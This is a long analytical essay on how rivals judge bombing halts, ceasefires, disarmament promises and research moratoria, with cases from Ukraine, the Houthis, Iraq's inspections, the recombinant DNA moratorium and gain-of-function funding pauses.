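Zelensky said Russia hit six energy targets on 12 October, according to *Kyiv reports Russian strikes on six energy targets despite Trump's ceasefire declaration* (2026). The next day it hit none, although one missile landed about a kilometer from a heating plant in Lviv. KSL's *Russia hits no energy targets in Ukraine for first time* reports that it was unclear whether this was deliberate. A single day without hits on energy targets is hard to interpret when Russia won't confirm that it promised anything. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Answer to Trump's Energy Ceasefire?* reports that Ukraine counted 76 attacks on its energy sites in one week that October.

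Ukraine's restraint was easier to see, but Ukraine was under pressure to hold back. It left refineries alone for at least two days after the announcement. By then, American officials had reportedly threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons sales. Deschide.md's *Putin declară că Ucraina continuă să atace rafinăriile de petrol rusești* reports that Ukraine's attacks declined after mid-October and resumed late in the month. Two industry sources estimated that the renewed attacks cut the volume of oil Russia refined by 45%. If the American threats explain the lull, Moscow could learn more from it about Washington's influence than about Kyiv's intentions.

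In November the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a winter energy truce. Peskov rejected it on the 26th because Russia "owes nothing to anyone", according to UA.News' *Peskov rejected the idea of an energy truce between Ukraine and Russia*. The Kremlin had already said a halt would give Ukraine a breathing space.

### Which ships did the Houthis promise to spare?

The Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement that controls much of Yemen, struck more than 100 vessels between November 2023 and December 2024. They claimed to be attacking ships linked to Israel to stop its war in Gaza, and later added American and British ships. After a ceasefire in Gaza in January 2025, they announced that they would again attack only Israeli ships, and reports of attacks on shipping stopped. The United States bombed them from mid-March to early May, and they fired at American warships.

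Trump announced on 6 May that the Houthis had "capitulated" and would not be blowing up ships any more. ACLED's *Red Sea hall mirrors* (2025) contrasts the claim of capitulation with the terms that Oman, the mediator, published a few hours later. S&P Global's *Shippers unlikely to return quickly to Red Sea after ceasefire* (2025) summarizes those terms: the United States and the Houthis would stop targeting each other, including American ships in the Red Sea and the strait at its southern end. The next day the Houthis said the deal did not protect Israel, according to Marine Link's *Houthi Ceasefire Deal Excludes Israel* (2025). Nobody had reported an attack on merchant shipping since January, so the first quiet weeks of the truce were not much of a change. S&P Global reported that shipping companies would probably wait for a prolonged period without attacks before returning.

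The pause in attacks lasted two months. On 6 July the Houthis attacked the *Magic Seas*, and the next day they attacked the *Eternity C*. Neither ship was American, and both sank. At least four sailors died, according to Gulf News' *Red Sea erupts again*.

Observers disagreed about whether the attacks broke the truce. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, argued that they did, because Oman's statement had also promised "the smooth flow of international commercial shipping". It acknowledged that the Houthis had not publicly attacked any American vessel since the truce. Al Majalla's *Alone and unloved, Yemen has been left to the Houthis and Iran* called the Houthis "good to their word" for that reason. Both can be right, because they judged the Houthis against different versions of the promise. Trump had described the widest version, but he did not resume the bombing.

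The Houthis could also claim they had followed their own rule. The Soufan Center (2025) reports that the Greek owner of the *Magic Seas* had at least three other ships that had called at Israeli ports. The Media Line's *Houthi Sea Drones Sink 2 Cargo Ships, Shatter Red Sea Truce* reports that a naval information center found recent Israeli business ties for both ships. Before that, the security firm Ambrey had said that the *Magic Seas* fitted the "established Houthi target profile", according to Fortune's *Crew abandons Greek-owned cargo ship attacked in Red Sea* (2025). A link to Israel is harder to see than a ship's flag because it can run through an owner's other ships. Such a rule is much less clear than the plain line Schelling recommended, and it gives the Houthis a great deal of freedom to decide afterwards which ships it covered.

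Attacks on other ships are poor evidence about whether the Houthis are sparing American ones. Suppose one ship in fifty on the route were American. If the Houthis attacked two ships at random, there would be a 96% chance that neither was American. The chance of attacking no American ships would fall to 5% only after about 150 random attacks. In July, the Houthis chose ships with ties to Israel rather than attacking at random. The number of American ships that passed within range unharmed would be better evidence, but it may have been small, since many carriers were still sailing around Africa.

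But by sinking two ships in two days, the Houthis showed that they could still attack after 52 days of American bombing. That ruled out a lack of means as the reason for the lull, so each American ship they left alone afterwards was better evidence that they were choosing not to attack.

The Houthis keep changing which ships they target. They attacked several more in the summer of 2025, and stopped after a new ceasefire in Gaza that October. On 20 July 2026 they declared an embargo on Saudi Arabia. Three weeks later an attack on the *Tihamah*, a small Egyptian-owned cargo ship, killed four of its crew. Marine Link's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) reports that Yemen's internationally recognized government blamed the Houthis, who did not claim the attack. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Reports Attack South of Bab el-Mandeb* reports that the Houthis' more recent strikes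 have focused narrowly on Saudi-linked ships. It also quotes the analyst Martin Kelly, who warns that their criteria tend to widen when fighting escalates. American intelligence analysts are helping the Saudis choose targets, which could give the Houthis a reason to widen their criteria again. Even if they have kept their promise on American ships so far, that is little evidence of which ships they will target next.

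### When a pause is informative

In these cases, whether both sides understood the terms the same way mattered more than whether the terms were written down. The 1968 understandings were unwritten, but the Americans had repeated them so often that Hanoi could hardly claim to have misunderstood. An analyst could therefore say two years later that Hanoi kept to them for about three months and abandoned them in February 1969. The Kremlin wrote down its terms in 2025, but an analyst still has to choose a start date before counting violations.

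A stated end date lets an observer test whether the restraint outlasts the obligation. In the first days of February 2026, Baev suggested judging Putin's intentions by whether he continued the halt as the cold deepened, and the attack soon showed that he had not. But keeping a short promise requires little sacrifice, and Russia could resume its attacks within two days of the Kremlin's deadline without breaking its word. An open-ended halt puts more at stake, but the other side may take each extension for weakness, as the memorandum of January 1966 warned.

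Most of these pauses began when at least one side gave up unusually little by stopping. The monsoon was coming in 1968, the warm season was coming in 2025, and in January 2026 Russia had probably just used up much of its missile supply. None of this was secret, so an adversary can check the weather, the usual interval between attacks and the condition of the targets before deciding how much a pause is worth.

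Rearming during a pause is weak evidence that a state plans to resume its attacks. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* assumes that Putin would use any ceasefire to rearm, and he probably would, but a government that meant to keep the peace would also restock in case the other side attacked. Rearming is stronger evidence when a state stocks up on weapons it needs mainly for the targets it has promised to spare, or positions them for an attack on the day the promise ends.

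### Tactics or the start of an agreement?

Such pauses are arguably mostly tactical. Governments used them to please Washington, wait out bad weather, repair their forces or prepare opinion at home for a larger war. They often attacked other targets instead, as the United States did in Laos and Russia did with Ukrainian railways. Leaders also tended to resume strikes when the military advantage returned. The 2025 energy truce did not lead to a wider ceasefire, and Honchar called it a change in Russian tactics.

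The 1968 halt is the best evidence that pauses can help. It led to talks in Paris among all four parties, although South Vietnam stayed away at first and the delegations argued for weeks about the shape of the table. An agreement followed in January 1973, but only part of the credit belongs to the halt, because the military understandings had broken down long before and more than 20,000 additional Americans and far more Vietnamese had died in the meantime. In 2026, Baev thought the January halt might be a step toward a settlement because it came out of a new negotiating format in Abu Dhabi. The American truce with the Houthis was narrow, but it let both sides end a costly campaign without settling anything else.

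The two views are compatible. Johnson and Hanoi both had tactical reasons to stop in 1968, but the halt still led to talks because they had agreed in advance who would attend. In the later pauses, the enemies had not agreed on a comparable next step. One success is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that observers should ask what the two sides have arranged to follow a pause, as well as why it began.

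Atalan (2026) argues in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* that a new truce could hold only with a narrow register of targets, independent satellite checks, and graduated responses to violations. The register would have prevented the arguments over gas sites and refineries, and satellites could have tested the competing tallies of 2025. The responses would be harder to arrange because someone has to be willing to carry them out. In 1969 and 2025, the United States let violations pass because responding would have hurt its own interests too.

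## Why is real but incomplete compliance often read as cheating?

A government that promises restraint usually has to impose it on other people. Its commanders may ignore the order, its allies may never have agreed to it, and a militia it supports may want the promise to fail. The adversary sees what these people do and has to infer what the government intended. If the adversary overestimates the government's control, it will mistake their violations for government policy.

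### Soldiers who break their government's word

The laws of war are a large collection of such promises. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, points out that these laws bind individual soldiers as well as states. A government may sincerely intend to spare prisoners while its soldiers at the front shoot enemies who try to surrender. Armies depend on soldiers to report such crimes, but soldiers are often reluctant to inform on their comrades.

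The enemy knows even less, and Morrow argues that when many individuals are committing violations, it may be impossible to tell their crimes from official policy. A state can answer a policy of violations with a policy of its own, but if the cause is indiscipline, it does better to press the other government to train and punish its troops. Retaliation can also spread violations. In the Pacific war, some Japanese soldiers pretended to surrender to lure Americans into the open, and American troops responded by ignoring white flags.

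Morrow tested his ideas on a data set of compliance in twentieth-century wars. *Gaming the Laws of War*, a New Rambler review of his later book, calls his work the most comprehensive study of the question. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* reports that average compliance was lower on issues where individuals had more opportunity to commit violations. States have generally kept the treaties on chemical weapons and generally violated the limits on attacking civilians, while their record on prisoners is mixed.

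He also found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Ratification is therefore some evidence of what a democracy will do, but almost none of what a dictatorship will do. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified.

An observer should learn less about a government's sincerity from a violation that soldiers can commit on their own than from one that usually needs orders. Suppose an observer gives a government a 30% chance of being sincere, and soldiers kill prisoners in 30% of months under a sincere government and 40% under an opportunist. One month of killings then lowers the observer's belief only to about 24%. Gas needs special munitions and usually orders from above. If a sincere government's forces would use it in 1% of months and an opportunist's in 40%, one gas attack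 lowers the belief to about 1%. These rates are invented, but Morrow's ranking suggests that real ones differ in the same direction.

Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s was a violation of the second kind, and nobody could plausibly blame it on a few undisciplined soldiers. Iraq denied it, and one of its generals swore that he had never seen a chemical weapon, but added that he would not hesitate to use them if allowed.

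Submarine warfare falls in between. Morrow treats ship captains as the people the state has to control, because they decide whether to obey the rules on sinking unarmed merchant ships. A U-boat commander in 1916 made that decision alone, while looking through a periscope. One sinking without warning was therefore modest evidence against Bethmann's government, though a series of them by commanders who went unpunished would have been stronger evidence.

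Morrow's ranking doesn't prove that poor control causes most violations, because the issues that leave individuals less scope to commit violations may also be the ones where violations are easier to see and punish. An adversary may also care little about the cause. If a sincere government can't stop its soldiers from killing prisoners, its promise protects the prisoners no better than an opportunist's would.

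### Attacks meant to discredit a promise

Kydd's reassurance model assumes that each state controls its own gestures, but a third party can sometimes interfere. In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) model extremists who use violence to wreck a peace agreement between more moderate groups. The extremists can exploit the moderates' uncertainty about each other because the side under attack cannot tell whether the other side's leader tried and failed to prevent the violence or let it happen.

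In this account, the damage depends on how strong the leader seems. The following numbers show why, though they are not from the model. A government might think there is a 60% chance that the other side's leader is trustworthy. An untrustworthy leader does nothing to stop the extremists, who then carry out an attack 80% of the time. A trustworthy leader tries to stop them.

| How well a trustworthy leader can control extremists | Chance of an attack despite the leader's efforts | Trust after an attack | Trust after no attack |
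|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 10% | 16% | 87% |
| Badly | 70% | 57% | 69% |

After an attack, the government loses most of its trust in a leader who could have prevented it, and hardly any in one who could not. A leader who boasts of firm control therefore gets more credit when there are no attacks but takes the blame for every failure. Admitting weakness protects a leader's reputation for honesty, but it shows the government that the promise will not stop all the attacks.

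Kydd and Walter applied the model to the Israeli–Palestinian peace process of the 1990s. In January 1996 Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian presidency by a landslide, which made him look strong. Hamas, which opposed the peace process, carried out a series of suicide bombings in February and March, and in May Israeli voters narrowly elected Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the agreements with Arafat. In Northern Ireland, a republican splinter group killed 29 people at Omagh in August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement, but the agreement survived. Because the bombers had openly broken with the main republican movement, few people thought its leaders had secretly approved the attack.

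Two cases that differ in many other ways can't confirm the model, but it does imply that an observer should ask who gains if the promise collapses. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, use the term "spoiling" for attacks meant to cause such a collapse. A militia or a faction of officers that opposes a ceasefire has the same motive. Its attacks are likely to come just before a vote or a round of talks, when a sincere government would most want quiet. But an opportunistic government can secretly encourage a militia and then disown it, so suspicious timing does not clear the government.

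### Iraq's disarmament without records

Iraq gave up its forbidden weapons in 1991 but could not convince others that it had. Unlike most of the promises considered so far, this one was checked by inspectors, who worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and again from November 2002 until shortly before the American-led invasion of March 2003. The case therefore illustrates the limits of verification as well as observation.

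United Nations Security Council Resolution 687, which ended the Gulf War in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, completely and verifiably. Inspectors could go anywhere. In return, the Council could lift the sanctions it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait, but it didn't have to.

Braut-Hegghammer (2023) reconstructed the Iraqi side of the inspections from captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. Iraq's weapons scientists advised admitting everything at once because inspectors would easily find programs that employed thousands of people. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what he thought outsiders already knew.

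The plan failed within weeks. Inspectors photographed a truck convoy carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons program. Iraq denied that the program existed, then admitted it a few days later. U.S. officials came to call this pattern "cheat and retreat".

That summer Iraq secretly destroyed its remaining chemical and biological weapons, which it had not declared. Officials later explained, independently of one another, that they had feared an attack if they admitted to weapons nobody knew about. They also destroyed most of the records. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* says this left the inspectors with an impossible mission, since they had to establish exactly what Iraq had once possessed. They could confirm that a bunker was empty, but not how many bombs Iraq had burned or buried in the desert.

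In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq's noncompliance was "driven more by a desire to preserve future options" than by fear of exposing its past. Braut-Hegghammer calls this judgment sensible but finds that nobody seriously revisited it. By 1992 the UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq was no longer a threat to the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. In late 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, but the sanctions stayed in place.

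Members of the Security Council disagreed about how to treat Iraq's partial compliance. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on the case, explains that France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions gradually as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Saddam complained to his advisers in 1998 that Iraq had met 95% of the resolutions' requirements in three years, and that the last 5% might take another ten.

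### Why confession backfired

In the spring of 1995, inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had made biological weapons. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it and end the matter. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons among its chemical declarations, so a confession would reopen every file. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July that it had produced large quantities of biological agents but made the implausible claim that it had not put any of them into weapons.

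In August Kamel fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence. Iraqi officials, who didn't know what he would reveal, packed up the documents they had been hiding, drove them to a chicken farm he owned, and hinted that inspectors should look there. The papers covered weapons the inspectors had not suspected. A CIA review in 2004 concluded that this had been a "genuine attempt to come clean" while saving face, and that Iraq's major efforts at concealment had ended the year Kamel fled. But at the time, the disclosures strengthened the Western view of Iraq as "a successful and efficient deceiver".

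*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) names this problem. A state that has cheated must decide how much to reveal, but new revelations make sanctions relief unlikely and continued denial prevents it. The dilemma has a rational basis, because an observer learns from a confession both that the state cheated and that the observer's own detection methods were worse than it had thought.

A confession can sharply reduce trust just by showing inspectors that they are worse at finding hidden programs than they thought. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a state has disarmed, and that they would have an 80% chance of finding a hidden program. If they search and find nothing, their belief that the state has disarmed should rise to about 68%. Then the state confesses to a large program they had missed, and they realize that their chance of finding one was only 30%. Given the same empty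 search, they should now put the chance that the state has disarmed at only about 38%. Their belief falls by 30 points even if the confession doesn't change their view of the state's intentions.

But a confession can improve later searches. Inspectors learned from the chicken farm documents which scientists, suppliers and buildings to investigate, so finding nothing after 1995 should have been better evidence of compliance than finding nothing before. Missing records limited this gain. Aziz told Saddam that November that Iraq had admitted making 200 biological bombs and now had to prove that it had destroyed them.

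American policy also made confession less attractive. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The following year, Congress made overthrowing Saddam American policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them, and in August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors. They left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Later, some Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons programs, and outsiders had no way of knowing that their superiors refused because the programs would violate UN resolutions.

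When inspectors returned in late 2002, Iraq's leaders ordered full cooperation, but some officials didn't believe the order was genuine. Senior figures spent hours pleading with their staff to obey. Some scientists had hidden documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Even some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, so a foreign intelligence service had little chance of knowing whether he was telling the truth.

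Iraq's caution also made it look guilty. Its new declaration ran to thousands of pages, but officials left out some facts they had declared earlier because they feared that others would treat work with both civilian and military uses as a violation. They also ordered staff not to mention nerve gas in any communication. Iraq had none and wanted to avoid misunderstandings, but outsiders saw such orders as attempts to remove evidence.

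### Who was to blame for the disbelief?

*Cheater's Dilemma* attributes much of Iraq's incomplete compliance to its inability to control its own bureaucracy. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this but argues that it understates the other side's responsibility. It contends that Iraq complied when it believed compliance would bring relief and stopped when it concluded that punishment would continue regardless. It acknowledges that this does not explain why Saddam readmitted the inspectors in 2002, though by then he had no program to give up.

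The chapter presents no new evidence from the Iraqi records for the popular explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had weapons. UN inspectors suggested something like it as early as 1992, and American investigators reached the same view after the invasion, but the records more often mention fear of punishment for past violations. Braut-Hegghammer reads the discussions of early 2002 similarly. Iraqi officials considered publishing their old declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British claims. They worried about exposing former suppliers and missile secrets, but she found no objection that publication would reveal an active program.

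Some of the suspicion was justified. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, recalled that Saddam ordered the work to resume immediately after the Gulf War and changed course only under pressure. The CIA's judgment of October 1991 was thus at least partly right about the recent past. By 1993, Obeidi had concluded that the deceptions had become less a way to preserve the program and more a reaction to foreign pressure. The mistake was to keep applying a reasonable judgment after Iraq's behavior had changed.

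Governments that did not want war shared the belief. According to Braut-Hegghammer, all the countries of Europe and the Middle East thought Iraq might still have weapons or programs, and the American view of Iraq's methods persisted under presidents with different policies. A wish for war is therefore unlikely to have produced the belief, though it may have made some officials less willing to question it. Jervis criticized American intelligence for not being curious about whether Iraq might be hiding past embarrassments instead of present weapons.

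A state can also act on a suspicion it thinks is probably wrong, if the possible harm is large enough. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue on the blog Duck of Minerva that the United States invaded Iraq mainly to prevent suspected nuclear armament, which it expected to shift the balance of power sharply. On their account, explaining the war does not require a special theory of misperception. Other scholars doubt that weapons were the main reason. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into those who emphasize weapons and terrorism and those who think the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, better proof of disarmament might not have prevented the war. The history of the inspections is therefore better evidence than the invasion about how governments form beliefs.

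### How hawks, doves and spies read signals

The models assume that everyone who sees a costly signal recognizes its cost. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun tested this assumption in *The Price of Peace* (2020) with two survey experiments on the American public. They set the study around the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program, and compared how hawks and doves responded to costly signals of Iranian cooperation. The signals most changed the minds of people who had needed reassurance least, and so drove opinions further apart.

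Kertzer and his colleagues explain this by motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's outlook and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. A hawk can call a concession a trick or say that the other side gave up nothing by making it. This is a serious problem for Kydd's theory of reassurance, because hawks are the people who most need reassuring.

Hawks and doves would diverge somewhat even without bias, because under Bayes' rule, observers with different starting beliefs can update by different amounts on the same evidence. They may also disagree about how patient an opportunist would be. A hawk who expects opportunists to imitate sincere states perfectly may be mistaken, but ignoring a concession is reasonable given that belief.

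Political leaders and intelligence agencies tend to judge adversaries by different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, and the Reagan administration's views as the Cold War ended. Political leaders often relied on their own theories and on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored signals that required more sacrifice from the adversary. Intelligence agencies concentrated on the adversary's weapons, which they were trained and equipped to count.

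Neither trusting personal impressions nor counting weapons is reliably the better way to judge an adversary. Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing he could trust Hitler's word. Ronald Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev also increased his trust, and he turned out to be largely right. Agencies that count weapons are less likely to be swayed by personal charm, but they may be slow to notice a change of policy while the old weapons are still there.

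Leaders' reliance on personal impressions and intelligence agencies' focus on weapons particularly affect how they judge partial compliance. If a government stops using a weapon but keeps its stock, a leader who has met its ruler may see restraint, while an intelligence agency sees an undiminished threat. In Iraq, both methods failed. Nobody trusted Saddam personally, and analysts who could not see his stocks relied on old estimates of what he had once owned.

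### Honest failure or an easy promise?

Treaty scholars have a similar dispute about how to interpret noncompliance. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep the agreements they sign. In their view, states usually fall short because the terms are ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry them out, or the changes take time. The Chayeses therefore recommend clarifying the rules and helping governments comply, with a small role for punishment.

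Ambiguity can make even full compliance look like cheating. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain declared a 200-mile zone around the islands in which it would attack Argentine ships. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, killing more than 300 sailors. Britain had never promised that ships outside the zone would be safe, and Morrow cites a legal scholar who found no violation of the laws of war, but many people thought Britain had broken its word. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, notes that unclear rules can ruin cooperation that benefits both sides, and that precise rules are difficult to write in advance.

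George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered the Chayeses in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that compliance is often high because states prefer agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. For them, the important question is how much an agreement changes a state's behavior, which they call the depth of cooperation. Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. On this view, the fact that states keep shallow agreements without the threat of punishment is little evidence that they would keep deep ones.

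Suppose one state promises to scrap 100 old guns, 95 of which it already planned to scrap, and scraps them all. Another promises to scrap 100 modern tanks that it would otherwise have kept, and scraps 70. The first state kept its promise but gave up only five guns it would otherwise have kept, while the second gave up 70 tanks despite breaking its promise. An observer who looks only at the rate of compliance will wrongly trust the first state more.

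The historical evidence partly supports both sides. In the testing and weapons cases, the promises that lasted longest mostly required little sacrifice, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. Morrow's finding that reciprocity matters also supports their emphasis on enforcement. But he ranks issues by how much scope they leave for individual violations, which is closer to the Chayeses' point about capacity.

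Iraq's promise to disarm was demanding, because its officials thought chemical weapons had saved the country in the war with Iran. It gave those weapons up under sanctions and the threat of attack. Downs and his colleagues would expect a demanding agreement to need such pressure, although a state has less reason to comply if the punishment continues even after it complies. The Chayeses could reply that much of the remaining trouble came from lost records, disobedient officials, and a demand for "complete" disarmament that nobody could define in practice.

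Offering help, their preferred remedy, can also help distinguish honest failure from cheating, because a government that has misunderstood a rule or can't carry it out has good reason to accept, while one that is hiding something has reason to refuse. In 1991 Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave Iraq a chance to save face by suggesting that it might have misread the resolution. The Iraqis turned him down and insisted that they had no nuclear program, when they did. In early 2003, when Iraq had nothing left to hide, Saddam's scientific adviser, Amer al-Saadi, proposed ways of settling the remaining questions about the weapons destroyed in 1991, and Blix thought they could have worked within months.

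## How does pausing research differ from holding back a weapon?

Most of the promises discussed so far concerned weapons that a state already had. A pause in research restrains the work that might produce a weapon or some other dangerous capability. These two kinds of restraint often differ on five points that matter to a rival, and lessons from bombing halts and submarine pledges apply to research pauses only where the two are alike. A moratorium on nuclear tests falls in between, because it limits development by forbidding a step that instruments can usually detect.

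| | Halt in bombing | Moratorium on nuclear tests | Pause in laboratory research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rival can see | Nearly every attack | All but very small tests | Buildings, purchases and publications |
| Time before it notices a lapse | Hours | Hours or days | Months or years, if ever |
| Can one hidden lapse decide the contest? | Hardly ever | Rarely | Possibly, if the result is a new weapon |
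| What can grow during the pause | Stocks of existing weapons | Designs and preparations for tests | Knowledge and tools |
| What it takes to resume | An order | Months of preparation | Little, if the team and equipment remain |

Secret research is harder to detect than the use of a weapon. Outsiders may learn of an experiment only when someone publishes, defects or has an accident, as happened with the Soviet germ program under the Biological Weapons Convention. This delay matters more when the forbidden work can be finished quickly. Suppose a secret project takes a year, and a rival has a 10% chance of discovering it each month. The project then has about a 28% chance of finishing undetected. If permitted research produces better methods that cut the project to three months, the chance rises to about 73%. Permitted research can therefore weaken a pause even if nobody breaks the rules and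 the rival's intelligence is as good as before.

The earlier alarm model shows why cheating that could decide a war is hard to deter. With an alarm that catches half of all cheating and sounds falsely in 10% of periods, a state with a discount factor of 0.95 will hold back if cheating once would gain it no more than about 5.2. A perfect alarm raises that limit to 38. Cheating in the original example gained only 2, and sinking one more liner gained Germany very little. A secret experiment that led to a war-winning weapon might be worth far more than 38. If the weapon also left the rival unable to retaliate, even a perfect alarm would help only if it sounded before the work was finished.

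The danger is greatest when a state can use a research result almost at once, but few experiments produce such results. Most results need further experiments, then production and training, and each stage gives a rival another chance to notice.

A state that can easily resume research gives up little by pausing it. Breaking up a team or selling its equipment would be better evidence of restraint, although the scientists would still remember what they had learned.

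### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The first kind would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strains lacked. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, into a form that could multiply inside bacteria. The group asked only for caution in transferring other animal genes, and the rest of molecular biology went on as before.

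Nobody had the power to inspect laboratories. But a university scientist who broke the moratorium could get credit for the result only by publishing it, which would reveal the violation. This check was slow and worked only on scientists who wanted to publish.

Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the moratorium. No breach by a Western university laboratory is publicly known, so he was probably right about his own colleagues. But the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat at the time, partly to exploit the new genetics, and Soviet scientists reportedly carried out recombinant DNA experiments during the moratorium. Soviet biologists attended the conference that ended it, but they could not speak for a secret military program, so their attendance was poor evidence of Soviet restraint.

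The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 participants agreed to replace the moratorium, which had lasted about seven months, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to keep a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules for its grantees in 1976. The original letter had called for the conference, so scientists knew from the start what was supposed to follow the pause.

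The best-known lapse came later, when researchers had more to gain. In early 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public did not learn of it until that autumn.

### The pause in virus funding

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to such work, which they later extended to a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research, the usual name for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air.

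The pause did not cover routine testing of natural viruses, and agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The White House could only ask laboratories with other sources of money to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 NIH projects, but the NIH later let ten continue, so the initial count was nearly twice the number that stayed halted.

Funding agencies could read proposals and progress reports and withhold money, but they depended on what researchers told them. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, whether its work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell under the pause. The NIH decided the work did not, on condition that the researchers stop and report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to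 promptly report an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker. EcoHealth said it had reported the results. The NIH asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks but did not receive them.

The NIH had ruled that the work was outside the pause, and the disputed experiment may have taken place after the pause ended, so this is not a proven breach. It does show how an exemption can shift a dispute from what researchers did to how their work is defined. Critics still describe the work as gain-of-function research that the pause should have stopped.

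The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. Within about a year it had approved two H5N1 projects, led by the scientists whose ferret experiments had started the controversy. Three years without funding for that work had not broken up their groups.

Neither pause was meant to reassure a military rival, so both are better evidence about compliance and checking than about whether an adversary would have believed the promise.

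### The rules up to 2026

President Trump ordered a new suspension of high-risk life sciences research in May 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices that followed in May and June, the second of which covered ending or suspending such projects. The permanent policy, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that earlier rules relied mainly on lists.

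The ban still has large gaps. Research that might produce one of the outcomes can go ahead if an independent panel finds that it falls short of the prohibited category. The policy bans purely computational work, including the design of new organisms, only if certain foreign partners are involved. Stopping all privately funded work would require a new law, although institutions that receive federal research money must report such work every year.

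Researchers classify their own proposals and attest to the classification in writing. The panel may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is harmless, so a false statement has at least a 75% chance of going unaudited in any one year. A scientist who unexpectedly produces a forbidden result must stop and report it within 24 hours or risk losing up to five years of federal funding. These checks may well improve compliance, but they give a foreign government no access. The panel will publish annual reports, but they will omit anything sensitive for national security, which is the information a rival would most want to see.

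CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the implementation date, which matches the policy's 120-day deadline for listing foreign entities of concern. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance, and the 2025 suspension remains in force until that guidance and the new review system are in place. CIDRAP also reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. If ASM is right, the policy requires a real sacrifice, though mostly in openly funded science.

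### Technologies left unbuilt

Surveys of past technological restraint have found many more cases than most people would expect. Depending on the count, 31 to 38 states have pursued or considered nuclear weapons, and most gave up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. American planners also dropped nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several schemes for missile defense in space.

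These surveys warn that such lists are probably too short. A built weapon is hard to forget, but an abandoned proposal may survive only in a footnote or a classified file. Historians may also miss a decision to hold back because they assume the unbuilt technology could never have worked.

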